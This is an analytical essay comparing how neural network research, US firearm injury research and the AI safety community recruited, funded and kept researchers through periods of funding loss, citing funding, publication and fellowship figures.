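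Neural networks belonged mainly to the brain research that Lighthill favored. Olazaran notes that Lighthill gave this category as much attention as symbolic AI, which reflected the category's relative strength in Britain. The report therefore did little to cause the decline of neural networks, which had begun several years earlier. It did more harm to symbolic AI, which had displaced them. The American cuts affected SRI's mobile robot project, Shakey, so researchers who had left neural networks for a better-funded subject lost funding there too.

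In *What is science for?*, the historian Agar (2020) reads the report as expressing Lighthill's career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. Lighthill had once delayed a paper on aircraft noise for 16 months to rewrite it for engine designers. By his standard, automation served industry and brain models served biologists, but the middle category had no obvious user outside AI. Donald Michie, who led much of the robotics work at Edinburgh, disputed this, and he had chosen projects with industrial uses and helped start a software company.

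Agar also found that the council had steered Lighthill before he began, so the report was less independent than it looked. Part of the trouble was local to Edinburgh, where the AI researchers attracted talent and publicity but did little teaching. This annoyed colleagues in other departments, much as FHI later annoyed Oxford's philosophers. In 1982 Lighthill wrote that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish while Michie "moved to the sidelines". A funder's scientific review can therefore be partly a way to settle an argument over costs and personalities, and researchers who answer only its scientific claims may miss the reasons for the outcome.

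### How the official history took shape

In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran argues that the usual story exaggerates both what was proved and how completely researchers abandoned neural networks. In that story, Minsky and Papert showed that progress with neural networks was impossible and that researchers had to give them up. Their proofs did not settle what multilayer networks could do. Olazaran attributes the belief that the proofs ruled out neural networks in general to the rise of symbolic AI, whose leaders by then controlled jobs and research money and found it convenient to believe that there was no serious alternative.

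Minsky and Papert both helped to spread the story about *Perceptrons* and later qualified it. Minsky said in 1981 that the book had put a stop to papers on perceptrons. In *One AI or Many?* (1988), Papert retold the episode as a fairy tale in which symbolic AI is jealous of her sister, neural networks, for having access to "Lord DARPA", and sends Minsky and Papert to kill her. He added that more than half of *Perceptrons* was about what perceptrons could do. Neural networks were fashionable again by then, which gave him a reason to play down his part. DARPA repeated the official version in its own 1988 study, stating that it had largely abandoned neural networks for symbolic AI after the XOR result. Denicoff's account casts doubt on that order of events, at least for Rosenblatt.

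Olazaran goes further, arguing that technical superiority does not settle scientific disputes because scientists decide which side is superior while settling them. That seems too strong here. Widrow and SRI had tried and failed to train larger networks, which was a good reason to doubt the approach regardless of the politics. His narrower claim, that people applied the proofs to machines the proofs did not cover, is well supported.

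### Other departments, other countries

The people who continued in the 1970s mostly had salaries from employers with no stake in the argument over AI.

| Researcher | Main employer | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Stephen Grossberg | MIT, then Boston University | Mathematical theories of mind and brain |
| James Anderson | Brown University | Psychology of memory |
| Teuvo Kohonen | Helsinki University of Technology | Memory and self-organizing networks |
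| Shun-ichi Amari | University of Tokyo | Mathematical theory of networks |
| Kunihiko Fukushima | NHK, Japan's public broadcaster | Vision |
| John Hopfield | Princeton University, then the California Institute of Technology | Physics of biological systems |

Their work was cheap because a professor with a secure post could write equations and run small simulations without a large grant. Rosenblatt had needed a roomful of custom equipment. Decisions in Washington and London also had little effect on researchers at a Finnish university or a Japanese broadcaster. Europe became much stronger in the field than it had been in the 1960s. At Edinburgh, Christopher Longuet-Higgins supervised a doctoral student named Geoffrey Hinton, who studied how networks might interpret images.

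Researchers who took refuge in psychology and biology spent less time on how to build an intelligent machine, because their new colleagues wanted to know how brains store memories or wire themselves. Methods and people survived better than the original question. Grossberg, who taught at MIT until 1975, recalled indifference and hostility from Minsky and Papert. David Marr, who had published influential network models of the brain, moved to symbolic AI.

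Scattered researchers also missed one another's results. Anderson told Olazaran that people "were really doing the same thing, but they didn't know it". In 1974 Paul Werbos described a way to train multilayer networks in a Harvard thesis on prediction in the behavioral sciences, but few people noticed, and others reinvented it in the 1980s. A field can keep its people through a bad decade and still lose years of progress because they have no shared conferences or journals.

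### The revival

In 1979 Hinton and Anderson organized a small meeting in La Jolla, California, for people working on similar networks. Two years later a group formed at the University of California, San Diego, around Hinton, David Rumelhart, James McClelland and others. Several members were psychologists who had used symbolic methods and found them poor at explaining how people cope with errors and missing information. They helped bring neural networks back into AI and cognitive science. Work on parallel computers, which do many calculations at once, also made networks of simple units seem less eccentric than they had in 1969.

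Hopfield's work drew physicists into neural network research. In his 1982 network, the connections between units have equal strength in both directions. He showed that the network has a quantity, similar to physical energy, that never rises as its units switch on and off one at a time. The network therefore settles into a stable pattern, which can serve as a stored memory, and it can often recover the whole pattern from a damaged version. Physicists already had mathematics for this because some magnetic materials behave in a similar way.

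Back-propagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized in 1986, made multilayer networks useful. It replaces the perceptron's abrupt threshold with a smooth curve, so a small change in any weight makes a small change in the output. The computer can then pass the error backward through the network. Suppose the output unit has an error signal of 0.2 and a middle unit is connected to it by a weight of 0.5. The computer multiplies these to get 0.1, then multiplies the result by the slope of the middle unit's curve to get that unit's share of the error. It uses this share to adjust the unit's incoming weights and reduce the error. With this method, a network can learn XOR from examples.

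The field then grew quickly, by one count from 200 researchers in 1986 to 1,200 in 1988. About 60 people attended a physicists' meeting on neural networks in 1985, 160 attended the next one, and 1,500 went to an engineers' conference in 1987. In a 1990 survey of 700 researchers, three-quarters had entered the field since 1984, and electrical engineers were the largest group. The few who had persisted supplied ideas and teachers, but newcomers made up most of the revived field. When a speaker at the 1986 meeting mentioned that Widrow had done something similar in 1963, nobody recognized Widrow in the audience until he raised his hand.

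DARPA returned to neural networks after the field had started growing. Widrow directed its study of the technology in 1987 and 1988, which led to a proposal for $390 million over eight years. A DARPA manager called neural networks "more important than the atom bomb". The agency approved $33 million over 28 months, or about $14 million a year rather than the proposed $49 million. By 1989 most of the main American science agencies had their own neural network programs.

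### The second decline and the Canadian program

Funders played a smaller part in the second decline. In the 1990s many machine-learning researchers turned to support vector machines, which separate two classes of examples by finding the boundary with the widest gap on either side. Training a support vector machine is mathematically guaranteed to reach the best solution, whereas training a neural network can end in a poor one. On the small datasets and slow computers of the time, support vector machines often did as well as neural networks or better. Neural networks remained in use in industry, and by 1998 a system that Yann LeCun and colleagues had developed at AT&T was reading several million bank checks a day.

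Neither decline coincided closely with an AI winter. Neural networks lost favor in the 1960s while symbolic AI was prospering, and they boomed in the late 1980s as the market for expert systems, symbolic AI's main commercial product, collapsed. The two approaches competed for much of the same money and attention, so total AI funding is a poor measure of how either was doing.

Hinton spent most of the second decline in Canada. He has said that he moved there in 1987 partly because the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, now called CIFAR, offered him a fellowship, which let him do research alongside his teaching at the University of Toronto. The government's science and engineering research council also supported him. Sandusky (2024), in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, describes how Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded CIFAR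 to start a program called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception in 2004. The program's name did not include AI or neural networks, and the proposal combined the study of the brain with the design of machines that learn. LeCun took part from the start, according to Farrow (2019), in *Turing Award honours CIFAR's 'pioneers of AI'*.

The program was small. *Evaluation of Innovation, Science and Economic Development (ISED) Canada funding to CIFAR* puts the institute's core budget at about C$21 million a year from 2016 to 2021. CIFAR ran roughly a dozen research programs, so an equal share would have been less than C$2 million, and the institute probably had less to spend in 2004. ISED, a government ministry, reports that it contributed C$119 million to CIFAR as a whole in the three decades after 1987, or about C$4 million a year.

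CIFAR's funding was too small to run laboratories in several countries, but the members already had university posts. The money could pay for regular contact with one another, which they had lacked in the 1970s. Hinton led the program for ten years. In 2005 it held a week-long summer school in Toronto for 28 students, modeled on one he had led in San Diego. The school recruited newcomers while most machine learning researchers were working on other approaches, and it has since trained more than 2,700 people.

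In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever (later a leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team), entered a neural network in a contest to identify objects in photographs. Its error rate was about 15%, compared with 26% for the next-best team, and companies soon began hiring the field's researchers. CIFAR deserves only part of the credit, because the network also needed more than a million labeled photographs, which another group had collected, and fast graphics chips developed for video games. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) point out in *Neurons spike back* that the neural networks now called AI do not descend directly from the research field of that name.

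### Rosenblatt's other projects

Neural networks have a detailed history because they eventually worked. Failed fields rarely get one, which creates survivorship bias. Rosenblatt's other interests offer a small comparison that wasn't selected by outcome. In the 1960s he also tested whether memories could be transferred between rats, and he worked on detecting planets around other stars by measuring changes in starlight.

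Astronomers have since found thousands of planets by detecting the dimming of starlight. Research on memory transfer faded in the 1970s after other laboratories could not reproduce its most striking results. It had also been cheap and had attracted psychologists, biochemists and pharmacologists in more than one country. These advantages can keep people working on an idea long enough to find out whether it is right, but they did not make memory transfer work. In 1971 a funder would have had trouble telling which of Rosenblatt's three subjects deserved to end.

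## Firearm injury research in the United States since 1996

American researchers who studied gunshot injuries lost their funding because members of Congress objected to the subject, whereas neural network researchers lost theirs mainly because funders preferred another method. In 1996 Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from using its injury-prevention money to promote gun control. It also redirected the $2.6 million a year that the CDC had been spending on firearm research. The CDC then largely avoided the subject for more than 20 years, although no law prohibited the research.

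### The dispute over guns in the home

Mark Rosenberg, the first director of the CDC's injury center, wanted firearm research to repeat the success of research on car crashes. He recalled in KFF Health News' *Why Even Public Health Experts Have Limited Insight Into Stopping Gun Violence* (2024) that the government spent $200 million a year from the 1970s on research into safer roads and cars, and that death rates fell steeply without anyone having to give up driving.

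In 1993 a CDC-funded team led by Arthur Kellermann published a study of 444 homicides. The researchers compared the victims with neighbors of the same sex, race and age range, and asked whether each household had kept a gun or had problems with drugs or alcohol. They concluded that people who kept a gun at home had a higher risk of homicide.

The economist John Lott, a longtime critic of gun control, thinks this design is useless for showing cause and effect. Lott (2019), in *The Myth of the lack of Public Health Research on Firearms*, points out that people who die in a given year are more likely than their neighbors to have been in a hospital recently, but this does not show that hospitals cause deaths. Similarly, people in danger may buy guns to protect themselves. Researchers can reduce this weakness by adjusting for other risks but cannot remove it, and they would normally respond with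 a better study.

The National Rifle Association (NRA), the main gun owners' group, responded by lobbying Congress. Kellermann remembers a note from an NRA official telling him he had "graduated" from its public health file to a file of his own, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How the NRA Suppressed Gun Violence Research*. Gun owners also had some reason to doubt the CDC's neutrality. The gun industry's trade association quotes a CDC official, Patrick O'Carroll, as promising to "systematically build a case that owning firearms causes deaths" (NSSF, 2019). If the quotation is accurate, O'Carroll had settled on the answer before doing the research.

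### One sentence and $2.6 million

Jay Dickey, an Arkansas Republican who called himself the NRA's "point man" in Congress, attached a spending condition, known as a rider, to the CDC's budget for fiscal 1997. Under the Dickey Amendment, "none of the funds made available for injury prevention and control" at the CDC "may be used to advocate or promote gun control", but the amendment does not mention research.

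The Congressional Research Service's *Firearms-Related Appropriations Riders* (2019) explains that the final law left the CDC's total budget intact, although many accounts state that Congress also cut it by $2.6 million. An earlier bill would have made that cut. The report accompanying the final law directed the same amount to research on traumatic brain injury. Such a report is legally binding only if the law incorporates it, so the CDC might have been free to ignore the instruction, but the legislators who wrote it would also decide the agency's next budget.

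The rider lasts only a year, but Congress has renewed it or passed a similar one every year since. From fiscal 2012 it covered the whole Department of Health and Human Services, including NIH.

### How a rule against advocacy stopped research

CDC officials told Congress's auditors that they had read the rider as a ban on advocacy only, which left them free to fund research (GAO, *Safe Firearm Storage*, 2017). They cut back because the agency had lost as much money as it had been spending on firearm research, and because they learned that it could lose more if the research continued.

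The wording made caution easy to justify because it left unclear whether an agency promoted gun control by paying for a study that found a licensing law reduces murders. Under a separate law, a federal employee who willfully spends money in a way Congress has not allowed can go to prison for up to two years. The CDC could have asked the auditors for a ruling on a particular study, as the Congressional Research Service notes, but a favorable ruling would not have protected its budget.

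NIH came under the same restriction in 2012, but its officials told the auditors that this did not stop them from funding firearm research. Their statement supports a rival account in which the CDC's leaders were to blame. Physics Today quotes the columnist Michael Hiltzik, who condemned "a succession of pusillanimous CDC directors" for abandoning the field. The directors had more reason to be afraid than NIH did, because Congress had already taken money from the CDC's firearm program. In 1999 the CDC forced out Rosenberg, who attributed his removal to the work on gun violence. Soon afterward, some CDC administrators began alerting the NRA to research before it was published.

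Researchers also became cautious, and some proposals were never written. Daniel Webster of Johns Hopkins University won CDC grants to study community violence with proposals that avoided the word "guns". Mentors warned Megan Ranney, now dean of Yale's public health school, that the subject was "too politically fraught", according to the Los Angeles Times' *The GOP and the NRA want to stop gun violence research* (2023). A Harvard researcher told the auditors that he discouraged new students from specializing in firearms because they could not make a living that way. He worked partly on obesity himself because it had more funding.

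Official clarifications did little to change this. After the Sandy Hook school shooting, President Obama ordered the CDC in January 2013 to study gun violence, and in 2018 Congress acknowledged in a statement that the CDC had the authority to do so. Webster predicted in MPR News' *Proposed budget allows CDC to study gun violence, researchers skeptical* (2018) that the agency would still support only uncontroversial projects, such as mediation between gangs. The CDC resumed firearm research on a larger scale only when Congress gave it money specifically for that purpose. It did so even though Dickey's rider was still in force, so fear of losing money had probably done more to stop the research than the wording of the law.

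### Comparing guns with other causes of death

The best-known estimate of the shortfall comes from Stark and Shah (2017), in *Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence*. They took 30 leading causes of death in the United States and compared each cause's death rate with the federal research money and medical publications devoted to it from 2004 to 2015. They then fitted a line of this form:

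log(funding) = *a* + *b* × log(death rate)

The numbers *a* and *b* are those that best fit all 30 causes. Logarithms let one line cover both heart disease and hernias, whose death tolls differ enormously. The line gives the predicted funding for any death rate, and Stark and Shah fitted a second line for publications.

| | Predicted for gun violence | Actual | Actual as a share of predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
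| Federal research funding | $1.4 billion | $22 million | 1.6% |
| Publications | 38,897 | 1,738 | 4.5% |

Relative to its death rate, gun violence had the fewest publications and the second-least research funding of any cause of death on the list. Stark and Shah also reported that sepsis killed about as many people as gun violence, while sepsis research received roughly 140 times as much funding. That comparison is weaker than it looks because official mortality tables assign each death to one underlying cause, so their sepsis count omits many people who died after developing sepsis during another illness.

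Lott objects that death rates are a poor guide to how much research a subject needs. Drug trials and laboratories are expensive, while a criminologist can analyze police records cheaply and may publish outside the medical journals that Stark and Shah searched. These are good reasons not to treat $1.4 billion as the right budget, but they do less to explain why gun violence also had less funding and fewer publications than two other causes of injury, car accidents and poisonings.

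Falls received even less research funding than guns relative to deaths, although no lobby campaigned against research on falls. Injury research was generally short of money, so the Dickey Amendment cannot account for the entire shortfall. Stark and Shah's data also cannot show what the amendment changed, because they begin eight years after it.

### Did the research decline?

Lott calls it a myth that the 1996 amendment stopped firearm research. By his count, medical journals published roughly the same number of firearm articles each year from 1996 to 2012. The number of pages rose from 459 in 1996 to 753 in 2002, then fell to 456 in 2012. He rejects a claim by Mayors Against Illegal Guns, a campaign group, that academic publishing on the subject fell by 60% between 1996 and 2010.

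The two sides largely describe the same facts. Firearm research stood still while medical research as a whole grew. Lott reports that medical articles on all subjects increased by 133% over the period he studied. If the number of firearm articles stayed the same, their share of the total fell to 1 ÷ 2.33, or 43% of what it had been, a drop of 57%.

Other studies broadly support the finding that growth stopped. In *Scientific Publications on Firearms in Youth Before and After Congressional Action* (2013), Ladapo, Rodwin and colleagues compared firearm research on young people with research on other causes of death before and after 1996, and found that the firearm research had grown less than expected. *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018* found a decline that began around 2000 and lasted about a decade. It compared publication ratios, whereas Lott used raw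 counts, which probably explains much of the difference between their results.

Lott's most useful evidence is that little of the published work had depended on federal money. Only 3.2% of the firearm papers he examined from 1992 to 2013 acknowledged federal funding, and 15% acknowledged any outside funding. Many professors could continue on their university salaries because, he notes, they used data others had already collected.

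Research also depends on data collection. The CDC's national telephone survey asked about guns at home in every state in 2001, 2002 and 2004, then stopped asking. The reason may not have been political, because state officials dropped nearly all the survey's injury questions at the same time to make room for other topics. Congress has directly restricted another source since 2003, using other riders to limit what the federal firearms bureau can disclose about guns that police recover.

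Researchers saved one important dataset on gun deaths by broadening it to cover all violent deaths. In 1999 foundations paid for a pilot database, and David Hemenway of Harvard worked on it knowing that it would capture most gun deaths. The CDC later took it over, so the agency was collecting detailed information on shootings while it avoided gun research. The database covered 41 states in 2018, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, and now covers all 50.

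### Who stayed and who paid

Ranney recalled that around 2016 almost every scientist working on firearm injury prevention, just over a dozen people, met in one room. Many more published on the subject occasionally. Wiebe (2024), in *Shirtsleeves to shirtsleeves in three research generations*, counted "first-generation" authors, whose first firearm paper had no established firearm researcher as senior author. There were 14 by 1990, 31 by 2000, 48 by 2010 and 79 by 2020. So 17 entered in the 1990s and another 17 in the 2000s, the decade after the amendment took hold.

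New researchers kept entering the field, but by 2023 only 35% of the second generation had trained a third. This percentage is rough because some had entered too recently to have students, and Wiebe built his sample outward from prominent authors he knew. It still suggests that counting researchers can miss a failure to pass on expertise.

Researchers who stayed in the field drew on several sources of money. Garen Wintemute, an emergency physician at the University of California, Davis, spent about $2.45 million of his own. The Joyce Foundation in Chicago has given more than $33 million since the 1990s, an average of a little over $1 million a year, which is less than half of what the CDC used to spend a year. California provided $5 million in 2016 for a state research center at Wintemute's university, and New Jersey followed with $2 million in 2018. Dickey had come to regret his part in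 stopping the research, and he and Rosenberg wrote a letter supporting the California center.

Some private funders had a declared position on guns. Lott notes that the Fund for a Safer Future, a donor group that had $16 million by late 2013, also paid for campaigns for stronger gun laws. Congress had acted because it thought the CDC was mixing research with advocacy, but this left researchers more dependent on donors who funded both.

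Other federal agencies continued to fund some firearm research. Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research*, note that the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, still funded work on guns and crime after 1996. The institute was a poor substitute for the CDC on some questions. Suicide was a subject of 57% of the firearm studies that health agencies supported but only 7% of the institute's (4 of 60 papers), although suicides made up 61% of American gun deaths in 2015. The institute also supported none of the experiments in that sample, while the health agencies supported 27.

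NIH funding for firearm research began to rise after Obama's order. Lott cites a search of federal grant records that found an average of $1.9 million a year for firearm projects from 2011 to 2014 and $10.8 million a year from 2015 to 2018, mostly from NIH. Perhaps only a few of these grants were explicitly about guns. *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research* counted three NIH studies explicitly about firearm injury between the order and early 2016. Even so, the common description of 1996 to 2019 as a period without federal funding is wrong for the later years.

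### The return of federal money

In late 2019 Congress provided $25 million for firearm research in fiscal 2020, half for the CDC and half for NIH. The House had wanted $25 million for the CDC alone. Total federal support soon exceeded the earmarked amount, because NIH also funded firearm projects from its general budget. Lin and colleagues' figures for five agencies add up to about $54 million a year from 2020 to 2022.

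Stark and Shah's prediction of $1.4 billion over 12 years averages about $117 million a year, a rough benchmark for the recovery.

| Years | Federal funding per year | Share of $117 million | Source of the funding figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2015 | $1.8 million | 1.6% | Stark and Shah |
| 2015–2018 | $10.8 million | 9% | Lott |
| 2020–2022 | $54 million | 46% | Lin and colleagues |

The three counts used different searches, and the benchmark is not adjusted for inflation or the rise in gun deaths since 2015, so 46% is probably too high.

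Researchers came back to the field quickly. A research conference in 2019, the first in 20 years, had a few dozen presentations. In November 2023, more than 750 academics and professionals attended a conference in Chicago that had hundreds. Most of the 24 third-generation authors in Wiebe's study had appeared in the previous five years, and federal agencies were now paying for training programs as well as projects. The small group that had stayed mattered because new students needed supervisors who knew the subject.

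The data have recovered more slowly. *Information Needs and Data Harmonization* (2025) describes a data system that the long gap left "disordered and highly segmented" and useful mainly for narrow studies. For people who survive a shooting, the CDC has relied on estimates from a sample of hospitals, which included 66 when the auditors reported in 2017. Even with new grants, researchers cannot fully reconstruct how gun storage habits changed between 2005 and 2015, because nobody carried out the surveys at the time.

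### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

Within two weeks of returning to office in January 2025, President Trump closed the White House Office of Gun Violence Prevention, according to The Trace, a news site that covers guns. That spring the administration laid off more than 2,400 CDC employees. The agency's Division of Violence Prevention lost an estimated three-quarters of its staff, and dozens of people left the unit that runs its public database of gun deaths and injuries, according to a University of Michigan summary.

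The CDC's injury center as a whole had more than 700 employees in January 2025 and fewer than 400 by September 2026, according to *Safe States Applauds Bipartisan Call for Secretary Robert F. Kennedy, Jr* (2026), a statement by Safe States Alliance, an association of injury-prevention professionals. The association complains that new hiring procedures make the vacancies hard to fill. Its statement lists suicide, overdoses, falls and drowning among the center's concerns but does not mention guns. The omission may simply be for brevity, though Webster's old grant proposals suggest another reason.

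Congress has kept funding firearm injury research. The president's request and the House bill for fiscal 2026 would have ended the CDC's firearm research program. COSSA's *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) shows that the final law kept $12.5 million each for the CDC and NIH, the same total as in fiscal 2020. The Senate committee also told the CDC to choose "ideologically and politically unbiased research projects", so officials must again guess which studies might cause offense.

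When the CDC lost its money for firearm injury research in 1996, it still had experienced staff. In 2026 it had the money, but many of the people who knew how to choose projects and maintain the data had left. Restoring a budget line, which Congress can do in one vote, does not bring back employees who have found other work.

In June 2026, the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28, along party lines, for a fiscal 2027 bill that again cuts the CDC's gun violence work, according to *House bill puts $48.8 billion toward biomedical research while cutting CDC* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026). The Senate committee did not release its own bill until November 16, more than six weeks into the fiscal year (KFF, *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations*, 2026), so researchers began the year without knowing whether the CDC program would continue.

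## How the AI safety community recruits, trains and keeps researchers

When federal money for firearm injury research returned, few people were left who could train newcomers. AI safety is better protected against that kind of loss because nonprofits have built a training system mostly outside universities, and private donors provide most of the money for it. A programmer or recent graduate can go through it and become a paid safety researcher in a year or two.

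### Forums, offices and prizes

Much of the community's discussion takes place on LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum. Researchers post arguments and early results on these websites, sometimes instead of sending them to a journal, and training programs advertise there. Shared offices give people without an employer a desk near others in the field. MATS, a large research fellowship, has offices in Berkeley and London. BlueDot, which runs courses and makes small grants, is building a San Francisco campus for more than 200 people, according to Manifund.

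In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied four of the community's activities: online community-building (including career advice), forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. They argue that these activities have merged people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and threats to human survival into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge.

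These activities can reinforce one another. A forecast that AI will soon surpass people gives a student a reason to change careers now. A forum offers advice and company, and a prize rewards work on a question that someone in the community has chosen. But most scientific fields have shared values and favorite meeting places, and Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left parallel groups such as AI ethics researchers out of their detailed analysis, so their study cannot show whether this community is more close-knit than others.

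### From a first course to a paid post

Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and online forums, and goes to work for a company that builds language models. In 2026 the same student could have had much more formal training.

People entering the field usually start with a free online course from BlueDot Impact, which takes 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or part-time over several. They might then attend a bootcamp. ML4Good runs nine-day camps in Europe for about 20 people and looks for applicants who have already taken a first step, such as a BlueDot or university course. ARENA, a longer program in London, teaches the programming skills needed for experiments on AI models.

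A research fellowship is much harder to get. MATS matches about 120 fellows at a time with about 100 mentors, who work at AI companies, UK AISI, nonprofits and elsewhere. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers for summer 2026.

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
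| Invited to an interview or work test | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor's group | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

At MATS, language models did much of the scoring before any mentor saw an application. Competition for places has increased. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows completed applications rising from 878 to 2,210 in three cohorts, and Ryan Kidd, its co-director, once put the acceptance rate at about 15%. The share of applicants with doctorates also rose, from 20% to 28%, over the four cohorts before summer 2026. About a quarter of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*.

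For the program that starts in January 2027, MATS offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 for computing, and free housing and food. In summer 2026, the stipend was $15,000 and the computing budget was $12,000. At the new rates, stipends and computing for 120 fellows would cost about $5.2 million, roughly half of what the US center receives from Congress in a year.

The MATS summer program lasted 12 weeks. Fellows can then apply for six more months of funding, and MATS has recently accepted about 80% of those who do. A student who applied by the September 2026 deadline, started in January and received the extension could have an income until about October 2027, 13 months after applying. That leaves time to finish a paper and look for a permanent job.

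Applicants MATS rejects can seek a career grant instead. BlueDot has awarded $5.3 million in 84 grants to people moving into AI safety or biosecurity, an average of about $63,000, according to BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants*. Recipients must work on the transition full-time, report every week, and return any money left over if they find a job. BlueDot cannot send money to 23 countries, including China and India. It generally does not fund master's degrees or doctorates because it does not consider a degree the most direct route into the field. That is probably right for someone who wants to start soon, but a field also needs some people with doctorates who can become professors and supervise students.

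Repeated applications take up a lot of time. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) recommends that organizations share lists of good candidates, since many organizations test for similar skills. It also recommends that they show rejected applicants what a strong application looks like.

### How many stay

Most of the figures on retention come from the programs themselves.

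| Who counted | Group | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizers of a 2022 online alignment course | 342 people they admitted | 37% working in the field about two years later, up from 5% | They were assessing their own course |
| MATS | Alumni from before 2026 | 75% working in the field | No comparison with rejected applicants |
| Christopher Clay, an outside researcher | 647 people from nine fellowships | About 80% working in the field | No fixed definition of the field |
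| BlueDot Impact | Its course graduates | 25% in "impactful roles" within six months | "Impactful" could mean many things |

Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* samples people who listed a fellowship on LinkedIn, including some who had not yet finished. People who have left the field may be less likely to list their fellowship. Clay judged quickly, with help from AI tools, whether each person worked in AI safety, and warned readers to treat the 80% figure as a rough indication. Several readers were surprised it was so high.

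BlueDot's 25% is also hard to interpret. BlueDot has more than 10,000 alumni, and a quarter of them would be more than 2,500 people, over twice the public headcount for the whole field in 2025. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project* mentions only "100s" now working on making AI go well. The 25% may apply only to people who completed recent courses, or it may include jobs left out of the headcount.

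These figures don't measure how many people would have entered the field anyway. MATS chooses applicants who already have skills and motivation, and Kidd has said that many of those it rejects are proficient researchers or engineers. The 63 people on the summer 2026 waiting list would make a useful comparison group because mentors had ranked them just below those who received offers. If, for example, 75% of the fellows and 60% of the waitlisted applicants worked in AI safety two years later, the program would have raised the chance of working in the field by roughly 15 percentage points.

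Kidd suggests comparing MATS with what junior researchers would otherwise do, which is to apply for a grant, move to a city with many AI safety researchers and hope that a potential mentor answers their emails. Some would probably succeed, but more slowly. Kidd agrees that an independent evaluation would be better than an internal one.

The organizers of the 2022 course came closest to estimating its effect. By early 2024, 105 more of their participants worked in AI safety than when the course began. Of these, 85 had already wanted to enter the field. The other 20 had expressed no such interest when they applied, and the organizers believed most of them would not have entered without the course. At £440 a student, the course cost about £150,000, or £7,500 for each of the 20. If the course brought in only five people, the cost would be £30,000 each, which is still modest compared with a year's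 salary.

In a 2025 survey, MATS asked alumni what had helped them most. Of the 123 who replied, 32 mentioned better research skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. MATS warns that satisfied and successful alumni were more likely to respond. Even so, the answers suggest that MATS helps people partly by making them known to employers.

### How close ties keep people in the field

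Neural network researchers in the 1970s often did not know that others were working on the same problem. Today, an AI safety researcher who loses a job can keep up with the field through its forums and may find a temporary place in another program. Clay found that 11% of fellows went on to another fellowship and considers this inefficient, but one reader replied that some people need six months instead of three to change careers. A second fellowship also gives people somewhere to wait when employers are not hiring.

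Alumni create some of the jobs that later researchers need. MATS reports that around 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety startups, and it counts Timaeus among those startups. Some people from Timaeus helped found Resolution, where several former MIRI theorists now work.

The community can also drop a label that has become a burden. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. The essay presents this as a regrettable loss of interest in the wider question of how to do good. But it also means that people can leave the movement associated with Sam Bankman-Fried and keep working on AI safety.

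The same few people have roles in several parts of the system. MATS's *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)* shows that BlueDot's chief executive also mentors MATS fellows. Oliver Habryka, whose organization runs LessWrong, also started Lightcone Commons and is one of its evaluators, along with MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares and the blogger Scott Alexander. These overlaps help a promising newcomer find a mentor, a grant and a job quickly, but they also mean that someone who makes a bad impression in one place may have trouble elsewhere.

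### Do they all think alike?

Gebru, who objected to effective altruism's influence on AI research, described the movement as overwhelmingly white and male, and based largely at Oxford and in Silicon Valley. Other scholars have argued that AI safety's ties to the movement encourage uniform opinions and exclude outsiders.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that if AI safety is defined as preventing human extinction, researchers who care about safety for other reasons may feel unwelcome. They add that the public may overlook more ordinary dangers, and that people who doubt the predictions of extinction may oppose useful safety measures.

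Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh base their claim on a review of 383 papers. They searched two databases for work that combined AI terms with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed references from 11 influential papers, which produced 2,783 candidates. The papers they kept addressed eight types of risk, including attacks on a model and undesirable behavior. The review shows that a great deal of safety research has nothing to do with extinction. It cannot show whether the community on the forums thinks alike, because it left the forums out. The search also ended in November 2023, before most of the growth in government testing.

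Interviews offer some evidence against the charge that AI safety researchers all think alike. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts about how human-level AI might arrive, what could go wrong and what mistakes the community had made. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals, but more of them disagreed with standard opinions than the interviewers had expected. The sample was small and included only people already working in the field, who could disagree about strategy and still share assumptions that keep others out.

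Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often safety and ethics researchers work together. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers from the 102,329 at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classed 2,874 as pure safety and 2,959 as pure ethics, and the other 609 (9.5%) used terms from both subjects. They then linked every pair of co-authors, leaving out people with only one paper.

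Of these links, 83.1% joined authors of the same kind. Random pairing would have produced roughly half or less, depending on how one treats authors who work on both subjects. Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors from safety researchers to ethics researchers. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, appeared on 58% of these chains, and the best-connected 5% appeared on 88%.

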